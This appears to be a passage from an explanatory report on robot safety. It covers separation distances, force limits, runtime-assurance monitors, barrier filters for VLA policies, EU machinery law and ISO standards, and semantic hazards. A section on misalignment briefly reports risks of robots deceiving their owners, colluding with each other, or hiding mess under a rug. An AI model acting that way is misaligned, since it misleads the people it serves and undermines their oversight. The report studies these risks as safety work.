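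The protective separation distance is the shortest distance the rule permits between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot system. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explain its terms, it amounts to

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The first term is how far the person can move, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s). The second is how far the robot travels, at speed v_r, before it begins to brake. S_s is its braking distance. C allows for the part of a body that can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, a walking pace.

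Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes evenly to rest in 0.3 s. It covers 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. In the same 0.4 s, a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m. The total is 0.89 m before the allowances for reach and measurement error, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the person's movement.

A robot that reacts and brakes faster can work much closer to people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example of an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds, stops in 100 milliseconds and needs a separation of only 0.236 m. The example assumes a braking distance of 5 cm, which looks optimistic. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 25 cm, which would increase the required separation to about 0.44 m.

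The formula also works in reverse, to give the highest speed at which the robot may approach from a measured distance S. With a constant braking deceleration a, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

The table applies this to the same robot, with no allowance for reach or error, and compares it with the barrier filter from the knife example.

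| Distance to the person | Top approach speed under the filter, hand still | Top approach speed under the separation formula, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 m | 1.58 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.16 m | 0.12 m/s | 0 |

The separation formula is stricter mainly because it assumes that everyone is walking toward the robot. This makes it robust when the sensors can't measure how a person is moving, but it slows the arm down even when a worker is standing still.

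Working installations often simplify further. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a horizontally mounted laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed while both are empty. Once someone enters the warning field, the robot's speed falls in proportion to their distance from the protective field, and it stops when they reach that field. If the two boundaries were at 0.9 m and 1.9 m, the robot would run at half speed when a person was at 1.4 m. The allowance C is needed because a scanner that sweeps one flat plane cannot detect an arm reaching over that plane.

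A robot can work closer to a person when its controller has more detailed measurements. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that compute every position the robot and the person could occupy in the near future and keep the two regions from overlapping. If the system measures the person's pose continuously, these methods let the robot keep working while the person is about 0.2 m away.

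Software of this type is not the right tool for the slicer. If the blade keeps turning for two seconds after the power goes off, a person can walk 3.4 m before the controller reacts and the blade stops. The controller would have to keep the motor off whenever anyone was within that distance, so most delicatessens couldn't use the slicer during opening hours. A mechanical brake or a better guard would achieve far more than improving the controller. The separation rule also only ensures that the robot is at rest before anyone touches it, and a stationary carving knife can still cut them.

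### Force and pressure

The other common approach, power and force limiting, allows a robot to touch people as long as the force and pressure on their bodies stay below thresholds for pain or injury.

The controller can measure or estimate the force at its joints, but by then the collision has started. It also needs a speed limit that makes the collision mild in the first place. As a rough model, suppose that a part of the arm with effective mass m hits a hand at speed v, and that the hand gives way like a spring of stiffness k. If all the energy of the movement goes into compressing the spring, then ½mv² = F²/(2k), so the peak force is

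F = v√(mk).

With an illustrative effective mass of 4 kg and stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, an impact at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of 200 newtons. To keep the peak at or below 100 newtons, the arm must move at 0.25 m/s or less. The base layer can therefore apply the force limit to every task as a speed limit.

The real values depend on the body part and the shape of the tool, so someone has to measure them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* describes the 2025 standard's annex on these measurements as guidance. The annex covers the measuring devices, the springs and padding that stand in for flesh, and how to test the worst case. The article also notes that recent biomechanical studies have examined the approach critically.

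Force limits suit blunt objects. They would help with the slicer's sliding carriage, as long as the limit still leaves enough force to push the ham. They give very little protection from a knife, because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, is barely noticeable when spread across a palm of 50 square centimetres. On a 5 cm length of edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the same force produces a pressure ten thousand times higher. An arm that had to keep its knife's pressure harmless to skin couldn't carve anything, so sharp tools need a rule about distance.

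### A simple controller that can take over

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. Within ten seconds the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

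Hobbs and colleagues open with this incident as an example of runtime assurance. A complex primary controller does the job, while a monitor watches the machine's state and the controller's commands. When those commands would lead to an unsafe state, a much simpler backup takes over or alters them. The primary controller may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. The monitor and backup work the same way for all three, so engineers can verify them without understanding the primary controller and don't have to verify them again when it changes. This is probably the strongest practical argument for a base layer in a general-purpose robot, since the robot's maker may replace the learned model several times a year and its owner gives it new tasks every day.

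The barrier filter is one form of runtime assurance, and it adjusts commands by small amounts. The other form, switching, leaves every command unchanged until the last safe moment and then gives the backup full control. Switching interferes less often in principle, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can make the robot jerk back and forth if the primary controller keeps commanding motion towards the boundary.

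Switching also avoids the search for h. Before passing on a command, the monitor can simulate what would happen if the backup took over immediately afterwards. For the knife, the backup might be to brake and hold still. If the simulated arm comes to rest without getting too close to anyone, the command goes through. This check needs only a short simulation from the current state, so there is no need to map all the safe states. However, the prediction depends on a model of the arm and the people around it, and it becomes more sensitive to noise the longer the backup takes.

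Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to some confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it. A backup that constantly has to intervene would keep the arm safe but prevent it from slicing much ham for customers.

### Filters beneath learned policies

Experimenters have now added such filters to vision-language-action (VLA) models and found both benefits and drawbacks. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes adding one to π0.5 without retraining the model. At the start of each episode, a second model identified the object to avoid, a detector located it in the camera images, and software enclosed it in an ellipsoid. The filter then kept that ellipsoid apart from five others covering the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm.

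The tasks for a small physical arm included placing a sugar cube in a cup while a person carried a bottle or a box across the arm's path. With the filter, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes, compared with 11 contacts in 16 episodes without it. The arm completed the placement 11 times with the filter and 13 times without it. The reduction in contacts is large, but with so few episodes the difference of two placements could easily be chance.

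In Agarwal's simulations, which covered six patterns of movement with 624 episodes for each, the filter reduced the rate at which the robot disturbed the obstacle from 65.6% to 27.3%. Overall task success hardly changed, going from 62.9% to 61.4%, and the share of episodes that the robot finished without disturbing the obstacle rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. However, in tests of a slightly simpler version with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed at its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. The learned model commits to ten actions at a time and does not observe the filter's corrections while carrying out those actions, so it may keep directing the robot along a path that the filter has blocked.

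Better sensing would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, the complete system disturbed it in 22.4% of episodes, and a version given the obstacle's exact shape and movement still disturbed it in 18.4%. Some of these collisions may have happened because the arm's elbow and upper arm had no ellipsoids and the filter only approximated how the forearm would move.

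*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding, which is especially important when the object is a knife. Cameras and laser scanners mark which small cubes of space contain something, without identifying specific hazards. Software then computes a function h that is zero on every surface and positive in the free space between. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% for the unfiltered model to 91.2% with the filter, but reached only 76.7% when the filter ignored the held object.

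Average task success in these simulations rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, because some collisions had been causing tasks to fail. But in a group of tasks in which the robot had to fetch different objects, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the system on a full-sized arm that had learned from 430 demonstrations to put a banana in a bowl. In one continuous run it did this twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and h stayed positive throughout. They present the hardware runs as examples and don't give a count of trials, so the runs are good evidence that the computation is fast enough for a real arm but weak evidence about how often the system fails.

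This system treats every surface as an obstacle, including the banana, so the software has to clear a box around the target from its obstacle map before the arm can pick it up. At the delicatessen, the target would be the ham, and if a colleague had her hand on it, clearing the ham could also clear her hand from the map.

### When no command is permitted

A filter chooses the best command that satisfies its constraints, but sometimes no command does. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between safety constraints and motor limits, such as the one faced by the arm that could retreat at only 0.5 m/s. For systems with linear equations of motion, the paper derives tests that an engineer can run beforehand to find regions where a permitted command always exists. A robot arm near a person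 is not a linear system, so the tests do not apply to it directly.

Safety constraints can also conflict with each other, and a stronger motor does not fix this. Suppose the knife is midway between two hands, 15 cm from each, and both close in at 0.5 m/s. For each hand, h is 0.05, so with α = 2 neither distance may shrink by more than 0.1 m/s. The constraint for the left hand requires the knife to move right at 0.4 m/s or more, while the constraint for the right hand requires it to move left at 0.4 m/s or more. The arm can satisfy both if it is free to lift the knife out of the way, but it cannot if they are under a low shelf.

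When a controller cannot satisfy all its constraints at once, it could stop, satisfy the more important constraint, or spread the violation so that the knife ends up equally far from both hands. Agarwal's implementation records the failure and carries out the learned model's original command. That may be acceptable in a laboratory where the obstacle is a box. In a base layer, it would remove the protection in the situations that are hardest to handle, and an engineer who had read only the equations would not expect this.

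### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is the usual fallback because an arm bolted to a counter can hold still indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues note that many machines cannot do this. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle in clear air. An arm that has trapped somebody's finger should not hold still either, because it would keep pressing on the finger.

A humanoid that has to balance is more like the aircraft than the arm, because freezing can make it fall. In a rough model, the robot is a weight on top of a stick, 0.9 m above the ground. If it freezes with the weight at rest 5 cm beyond the supporting foot, gravity carries the weight to about 18 cm beyond the foot in 0.6 seconds, and the fall keeps accelerating. If a humanoid carrying a knife froze in that position because a child ran up to it, it would fall with the knife in its hand, possibly on the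 child. To stop safely, it may need to take another step, perhaps towards the child.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) lists a filter that adjusts a remote operator's commands to a humanoid called the G1, and another that constrains learned movements on the same robot, in simulation and on the physical machine. A base layer for humanoids would also need a backup that ends in a balanced stance, and would have to check that the robot can reach that stance from wherever it is. Balance then becomes another constraint in the same program, which makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all.

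### What a proof covers

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a Future of Life Institute document, describes the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified machine can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong.

Agarwal is unusually explicit that his filter's guarantee holds only if the hazard does not move, the robot and the hazard are known exactly, the robot starts from a safe point, and a permitted command exists at every instant. The working system meets none of these conditions reliably, so he treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a consequence of the theorem.

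Small departures from the assumptions can quickly use up a 10 cm margin. Agarwal's filter runs twenty times a second, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 8 cm between steps. The filter updates the hazard's position only every fifth step, by which time the hand has moved 40 cm. In his simulations, the estimated position of a moving obstacle was off by nearly 5 cm on average. A larger margin compensates for some of this, as the allowances in the separation formula do, but it also keeps the knife further from the food whenever anyone is near. No margin helps if the sensors miss the hand altogether. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, Agarwal's system did the mathematics correctly but guarded the wrong object because the second model had supplied a plausible but incorrect name.

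The specification can be wrong even when every assumption holds. According to the survey, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and nobody can verify the specification itself because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. If the engineer had defined d as the distance to the nearest hand, a filter that kept h at or above zero for every hand in the shop would satisfy its specification even while the arm swung the knife past a customer's face.

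## The case for assessing each application separately

People who want a separate assessment of every application argue that most robot hazards depend on where the robot is used, which the arm's maker doesn't know. An engineer who spent an afternoon behind the delicatessen counter, for example, would see customers lean over it and would include the risk to their faces in the specification. She could not have learned about that risk from the arm or its manufacturer.

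### The same arm with a sponge and with a blade

A limit on pushing force protects a person while a robot arm wipes the counter beside her with a sponge. But if the arm picks up a carving knife, it can cut her badly without exceeding that limit.

Industrial standards account for differences between applications by limiting both pressure and force. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a firm that sells machine-safety software, explains that pressure limits matter most for contact with sharp edges, such as those of a tool or workpiece, while force limits matter for broad contact, such as with a padded arm. The standards also distinguish between pushing a hand away and clamping it. Which of these happens depends on the installation, because an arm that pushes a hand away in open space will clamp it if there is a refrigerator behind the hand.

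An assessor can therefore approve an application as "collaborative", meaning suitable for sharing a workspace with people, but not a robot by itself. The automation supplier IDEC tells its customers this. Under the current definitions, the application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot, its tool and the surrounding machinery.

A supporter of default constraints could reply that the controller should switch to a distance rule whenever the arm holds something sharp. That works if somebody has specified which tools are sharp and where their edges are. But when the workpiece itself is sharp, as with a broken jar or a sheet of steel, that information has to be supplied for each job.

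### A risk assessment of the slicing cell

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the steps of a risk assessment. These steps are easy to apply to the slicing cell, which consists of the arm, the slicer and the space around them.

The assessor begins with the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended use might be slicing boneless cooked ham on one slicer, during opening hours, with trained staff nearby. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Here, the assessor can expect someone to hold the last few centimetres of ham against the blade by hand because the clamp cannot grip them, someone to wedge the guard open after it has jammed three times in a morning, and a new employee to tell the arm to slice frozen meat.

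Next, she lists the hazards. The first is the turning blade, but a blade at rest can also cut the person who cleans it. The carriage can trap a finger, the mechanism can catch a sleeve, and the arm's elbow can hit someone who stands up from the refrigerator. The slicer might also start by itself when power returns after an outage.

She then estimates each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability. For the turning blade, a rough estimate of injuries per working day is

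n × p × q,

where n is the number of times a day that the colleague reaches past the slicer while it runs, p is the chance that a reach would bring her fingers to an unguarded blade, and q is the chance that the guard fails to protect her. Suppose she reaches past it 40 times a day, p is 1 in 2,000, and there is no guard, so q is 1. The estimate is one injury every 50 working days. The injury could be a lost fingertip, which is permanent, so when the assessor evaluates the risk she will certainly decide to reduce it. She might have tolerated bruised knuckles at the same rate.

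The Regulation requires her to first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself. Moving the wrapping paper to the other side of the counter might cut the reaches from 40 a day to one. This costs nothing and works even when everyone is tired.

Guards and protective devices come second. A fixed guard, which comes off only with a tool, can cover the part of the blade that doesn't cut. A movable guard can cover the rest, with a switch that turns off the power when the guard opens. If the blade coasts for two seconds, the movable guard also needs a lock that holds it shut until the blade stops.

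Warnings, training and protective equipment come last, and only for the risks that remain. The shop might give cleaners cut-resistant gloves and teach them to treat a stationary blade as dangerous.

| Arrangement at the counter | n | q | Working days per expected injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 40 | 1 | 50 |
| Paper moved | 1 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Paper moved, guard fails 1 time in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
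| The same guard, but staff wedge it open one day in ten | 1 | about 0.11 | about 18,000 |

The figures are invented, and an assessor without good data usually works with categories such as "rare" and "likely". But the figures show how much the estimate depends on the shop. The position of the paper changes it by a factor of 40 and the staff's habit of wedging the guard open changes it by a factor of 11, though neither is a property of the arm. The last row is probably too optimistic, since people wedge the guard open when the slicer jams, which is also when they put their hands in.

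Each measure can create new risks, so the assessor repeats the steps. For instance, a cut-resistant glove can get caught in the carriage, so she may have to forbid gloves while the machine is running.

The European Union's Regulation has separate rules for the technician who needs to watch the blade turn with the guard off. The machine may run this way only in a special mode that disables every other mode, works only while someone holds a control, reduces the risk of the hazardous movements, and prevents the machine's sensors from triggering them. If a designer cannot meet all four conditions, the mode must activate other measures that make the work area safe. The emergency stop must work throughout. This mode is an override in the sense used here, but its conditions come from an assessment of one machine.

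### From evidence to a claim about one counter

The assessor still has to convince other people that these measures are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. At the delicatessen, the main claim might be that the arm can slice boneless ham on this slicer, at this counter, during opening hours, without an unacceptable risk of cutting anyone.

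The argument divides this claim into smaller, checkable ones. One might be that nobody can reach the blade while it turns. This would be true if the guard has no gap wide enough for a finger, the guard stays locked until the blade stops, and the motor cannot start while the guard is open. An engineer can measure the gaps, time how long the blade takes to stop, and open the guard repeatedly to see whether the motor ever starts.

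If a mechanism passes n independent tests without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred successful tests of the lock support a failure rate below about 1%. These tests don't measure how often the staff wedge the guard open, so someone has to watch the counter or inspect it without notice to find out.

The case also records its assumptions. If the owner buys a slicer whose blade coasts for five seconds, a lock that releases after three lets people reach the moving blade, and the argument fails even though the arm hasn't changed. Some evidence can be reused across applications. The arm's maker can measure how far the arm moves after a stop command, and every integrator can use the result if the tool and load are within the range the maker tested.

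The technical file that the European Union's Regulation requires contains much of the same material as a safety case, including the machine's intended use, the risk assessment, the protective measures, the remaining risks and the test results. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how its makers tested it. A safety case adds an explicit argument for why this material supports the safety claim, so readers can check the reasoning for weak steps.

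### The rules in late 2026

Machines sold in the European Union in October 2026 still come under a directive from 2006, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. These laws state general requirements, and technical standards give the details. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but a machine built to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers if the European Commission has published the standard's reference for that purpose.

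The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for robots and another for applications and cells. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both in February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave them this legal status on 7 September 2026, but only under the old directive, whose entire list of standards lapses when the Regulation replaces it. The first list under the Regulation had not yet been published in April 2026, according to draft minutes from the Commission's expert group on machinery, MEG (2026). Integrators will need that list to include ISO 10218 to have the same presumption after January.

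Part 1 does not cover the hazards specific to the slicer. ISO (2025) notes in its scope that applications such as welding, laser cutting and machining can create additional hazards, and refers the reader to Part 2. Part 2 does not cover hazards from processing materials such as food, from uses with hygiene requirements, or from the presence of the public (ISO, 2025). The delicatessen involves all three, so its integrator could follow Part 2 completely and still have to assess the hazards from food processing, hygiene requirements and customers separately.

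Even ISO 12100, which sets out how to assess the risks of any machine, does not remove the need to assess each application. In a notice on the equivalent British rules, UK Government (2026) calls such general standards an essential framework but warns that applying them alone is not enough to ensure that a machine complies.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as mobile robots that fetch things for people at home. According to the British standards body BSI, it does not address robots in industrial settings. A delicatessen is a workplace that the public can enter, so neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fits it well. ISO/WD 25874, a working draft that ISO listed in January 2026, is meant to set common requirements for industrial and service robots.

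ISO 25785-1 is a draft standard for humanoids and other balancing robots. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves the integration of applications to a second part. In June 2026 it was at the committee-draft stage, when national bodies could still comment on the text. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. A company that puts a humanoid in a warehouse in 2026 therefore has no finished standard for robots that can fall over when they lose power.

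The rules on artificial intelligence are also unfinished. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July. The requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear there instead of applying directly through the AI Act, according to a memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

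Under the existing text, if a safety function depends on a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent assessment body has to examine that system. A hand detector that kept learning at the counter would clearly qualify. The wording is less clear on whether this covers a neural network that stops changing before the maker sells it.

### What the maker does and what the integrator does

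European law already divides safety assessment between the robot itself and its application. It defines partly completed machinery as an assembly that "cannot in itself perform a specific application". The usual example is a robot arm without a tool or a task. An integrator, who may be a person or a company, combines the arm with a tool, other equipment and a task program to make a complete machine.

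| | Maker of the arm | Integrator of the slicing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The arm, as far as anyone can assess it before installation | The complete cell, including the knife or slicer, the ham and the people |
| Protection | Built-in functions such as stopping and limiting speed | Choice of limits, guards, sensors and layout |
| Instructions | How to install the arm safely | How to use and clean the cell, and which risks remain |
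| Legal documents | Technical file and declaration of incorporation | Technical file, declaration of conformity and CE marking |

The integrator may be the robot's user rather than a specialist firm. Under the European Union's Regulation, anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as its manufacturer. A shop owner who connects an arm to a slicer so that they work as one machine may take on the duties listed in the right-hand column, perhaps without knowing it.

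The robot maker's share of the safety work is growing. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, written by someone in the industry, reports that the 2025 edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition. These are close to default constraints, since every integrator receives them with the robot.

Part 2 also sets a default for how reliable each function must be, graded by performance level. The default for a protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain triggers, is level d, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The default for an emergency stop is level c, which allows up to three. As IBF Solutions explains, the designer can accept the default or justify a different level with a more thorough risk assessment, which takes more documentation.

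The new edition also creates a class for very weak robots that are reasonably assessed as posing no significant hazard, and sets lower requirements for their control systems, usually level b. A small arm might qualify because its push is harmless, but it could still cut someone if it held a knife. The integrator has to assess that risk, because the class does not account for tools later put in the gripper.

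Current practice only partly supports the case for separate assessment. Under the standards, a robot's built-in protection is not enough to make an application safe, but each integrator does not have to invent a stop function either. This division of work depends on having an integrator, and a household that buys a humanoid directly has none, so the work in the right-hand column is left undone unless the maker does it in advance. The Regulation may not apply to such a robot, because it excludes household appliances that come under the EU's separate rules for electrical or radio equipment.

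### Good engineering without machine ethics

A robot arm doesn't need to reason about right and wrong to avoid crushing people. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that designing such an arm is "no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa", since it involves new programming problems but no new ethical ones. In their view, ethical requirements arise when a machine takes over work with a social dimension. For example, a bank's program for judging mortgage applications should be open to inspection and predictable to the people it affects.

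Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about how dangerous very intelligent machines would be, but takes a similar view of ordinary failures. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an interview from August 2019, he says that machines doing the wrong thing through inadvertence and incompetent design is a very large problem. He recommends designing them well, with the kinds of safety features engineers use everywhere. Engineers design for failure, he says, and should do the same with AI. At the counter, this would mean assuming that the camera will sometimes miss a hand, and fitting a guard that does not need the camera.

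Davis accepts that engineering without moral rules may not always be enough. He expects a machine with anything like human intelligence to need common sense, and thinks its makers can add moral rules when these become necessary. They could do this without first solving ethics, as long as they made sure the machine understood it well enough to avoid "spectacularly foolish and evil things".

These remarks are good support for treating a hand beside a blade as an engineering problem, but weaker support for assessing every application separately, because engineers can also build a well-designed safety feature into the base layer. A flame-retardant sofa is itself an example, since the maker builds in the protection without knowing whether anyone in the buyer's home smokes.

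### Orders that nobody assessed

The main objection to separate assessment is that nobody can carry it out for a robot that takes open-ended orders. Suppose a household robot can use 30 tools on 100 kinds of object in 10 places. That gives 30,000 combinations, even ignoring who is in the room. At one hour each, an assessor working 1,800 hours a year would need almost 17 years. Many of the combinations would be absurd or obviously harmless, but someone would still have to identify those, and each new tool the owner bought would add another 1,000 combinations.

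Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a version of this objection themselves. In their example, the designers of a toaster imagine bread and how it will react to the heating element. If somebody puts cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire, because the designers did not envision that use. They argue that a system working across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has met, needs a different kind of specification. Its designers would have to require that its actions not harm people, and the system itself would have to work out the consequences of those actions. They were writing about machines with general intelligence, but a robot that takes spoken orders already meets some situations that its designers did not imagine.

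Defenders of separate assessment reply that the robot should then do only what someone has assessed. The European Union's Regulation takes this approach. If a machine is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must prevent actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must also assess hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. It could assess perhaps 20 families of use instead of 30,000 combinations, and have the robot refuse everything else. One family might be slicing boneless cooked meat on any slicer with a locking guard.

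This works well in a warehouse or a factory, where the owner wants a few jobs done thousands of times and can afford to assess each one. It works much less well in a home, because people would buy a general-purpose robot largely for jobs that are not on a list. Under the Regulation, a change "by physical or digital means" can create a new hazard, so a skill that the owner downloads later may need protective measures that the original assessment did not cover.

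The restriction also has to work when people ignore it. If a robot understands spoken orders, it is readily predictable that someone will give it an order outside the list, and the Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough. The controller has to detect when an order, or the situation in which it would carry out the order, falls outside the permitted uses. For example, "slice the ham" may be on the list, but the ham may be frozen solid or have a child's hand on it.

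This kind of check has to run during every job, so it is a default constraint in the controller's base layer. Separate assessment can determine which uses are safe, but a robot that takes orders from anyone in the room needs a default constraint to keep it within those uses.

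## The case for letting the robot's general model judge

A household robot can injure someone without hitting them, pressing on them or exceeding a speed limit. If its owner tells it to clean the kitchen, it might mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. Sinha and colleagues give this example, along with handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. These are semantic hazards, dangers that depend on what things are and what they are for. A blanket on a heater can have the same shape, speed and weight as a blanket on a chair, so a controller that measures only these can't detect the fire hazard.

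The delicatessen arm faces a semantic hazard when it slices pistachio mortadella and the next customer, who is allergic to nuts, asks for ham. She is in danger even though the blade is nowhere near her. To recognise this, the robot needs to know that the mortadella contains nuts, that traces of it stay on the blade, and that the customer mentioned her allergy. People who want the robot's general model to judge each situation argue that only a model with broad knowledge can connect these facts.

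### Why nobody can finish the list

Sinha and colleagues see two obstacles to writing semantic constraints in advance. First, a safety filter works on a numerical state, and it is extremely hard to define a state that captures what objects mean as well as where they are. Second, they call it "infeasible" to list all the constraints, because so many of the dangerous situations are rare.

The number of combinations grows quickly, as it does when someone tries to assess every job. A home with 500 kinds of object has 124,750 possible pairs. The danger can also depend on who is in the room, since a baby can choke on a whole blueberry that a ten-year-old could eat safely.

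Supporters of default constraints can reply that one general rule, such as never leaving anything flammable on anything hot, covers thousands of pairs of objects. But the controller then has to know what is flammable and what is hot, or will be hot once a timer switches it on. Either someone has to list all of that too, or a general model has to decide, because the short rule leaves most of the judgement to interpretation.

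Semantic hazards also tend to take longer to cause harm. A knife cuts immediately, but a blanket on a heater may catch fire an hour after the robot has left the room. A filter that predicts the next second of movement would not intervene. Sinha and colleagues describe physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum, and leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum.

They conclude that the guardrails on a general-purpose robot may need to be "safety generalists" too. This is probably the best argument for relying on the general model. A robot that can cook, repair a car and look after a child, but whose safety software accounts only for distance and force, has no protection against most of what could go wrong in those jobs. The model that plans the cooking already contains a great deal of knowledge about food, heat and children, and it would be wasteful not to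 use that knowledge for safety.

### Misalignment and misuse

Sinha and colleagues classify risks into three groups: misalignment, adversarial actors, and contextual hazards, which can be physical or semantic.

Misalignment means that the robot acts against the values of the people it affects, even though its user means well. The plan can be at fault, as when a robot decides to turn off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. The movement can also be at fault, as when a robot correctly decides to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes them. Or the robot can produce a sensible plan and then do something else. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a model's judgement, because a good explanation doesn't guarantee that the arm will act on it.

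The same group includes behaviour that frightens people because they can't predict it, offensive gestures, and longer-term dangers such as robots that deceive their owners or collude with each other. A mild example of deception is a cleaning robot that sweeps rubbish under the rug. The evidence for the more alarming cases comes mainly from language models without bodies, so it is uncertain how far it applies to robots.

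Adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack the robot. They range from a user who tests whether it will obey a slightly unsafe request to someone who wants to use it as a weapon. Attackers may also tamper with a model's training data, its connection to a remote computer or its camera images. This category includes privacy risks too, because a robot in a home or hospital can record people in private moments.

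A distance rule helps with some of this because it restrains the arm whatever the user's motives are, but it can't detect that a polite request to follow someone around the shop is surveillance.

### Safety from training data to hardware

Sinha and colleagues reject the idea that engineers can first build a capable robot and then make it safe. They want safety to shape the following stages of its development:

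- **Training data.** Most published datasets show experts succeeding. A robot that has never seen a jar slip has little basis for predicting that one will, but recording dangerous failures can put people in danger.
- **Architecture.** A planner can apply semantic constraints while a lower layer enforces physical ones, though mismatches between layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. The robot also needs memory. If it loosened a lid earlier, it should not lift the jar by that lid now.
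- **Training.** Language models acquire much of their safe behaviour in a later phase called post-training, which robotics has barely developed. Simulated video could let a robot practise dangerous situations, but the models that generate it are poor at predicting what they have never seen.
- **Uncertainty.** The robot should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. It is hard to define "unfamiliar" for a model trained on much of the internet, and a robot that asks too often will exhaust the people around it.
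- **Deployment.** Guardrails check behaviour while the robot works, and either hand control to a person or steer the robot away from danger.
- **Hardware.** A robot without a sense of smell can't notice that the milk is spoiled, however good its model is.

This is a research agenda, and most of the entries describe unsolved problems. It also gives less support to relying on the general model alone than its emphasis on broad judgement might suggest. If sensors limit what the model can perceive and a lower layer enforces physical constraints, the model is only one part of the protection.

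### Writing rules that a model can read

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to show what has changed. Models can now read English, so an engineer can put the rules of a robot constitution before every request to the model.

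Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one in *AutoRT* (2024), a system for collecting training data with many robots. A large model looked at each robot's surroundings and proposed tasks for it, and the constitution guided both the proposals and a second step in which the model criticised them. People had written that constitution by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues considered it too limited to deal with rare dangers. Their alternative is to generate rules from thousands of imagined accidents, as follows:

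1. Take an ordinary picture of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person with a camera on their head.
2. Ask a model to suggest a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and have an image generator make the change.
3. Ask the model to imagine several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Cutting a table leg with the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler.
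4. In the same step, have the model write rules that would prevent the bad outcomes. One of them was never to point a running chainsaw at any living being.
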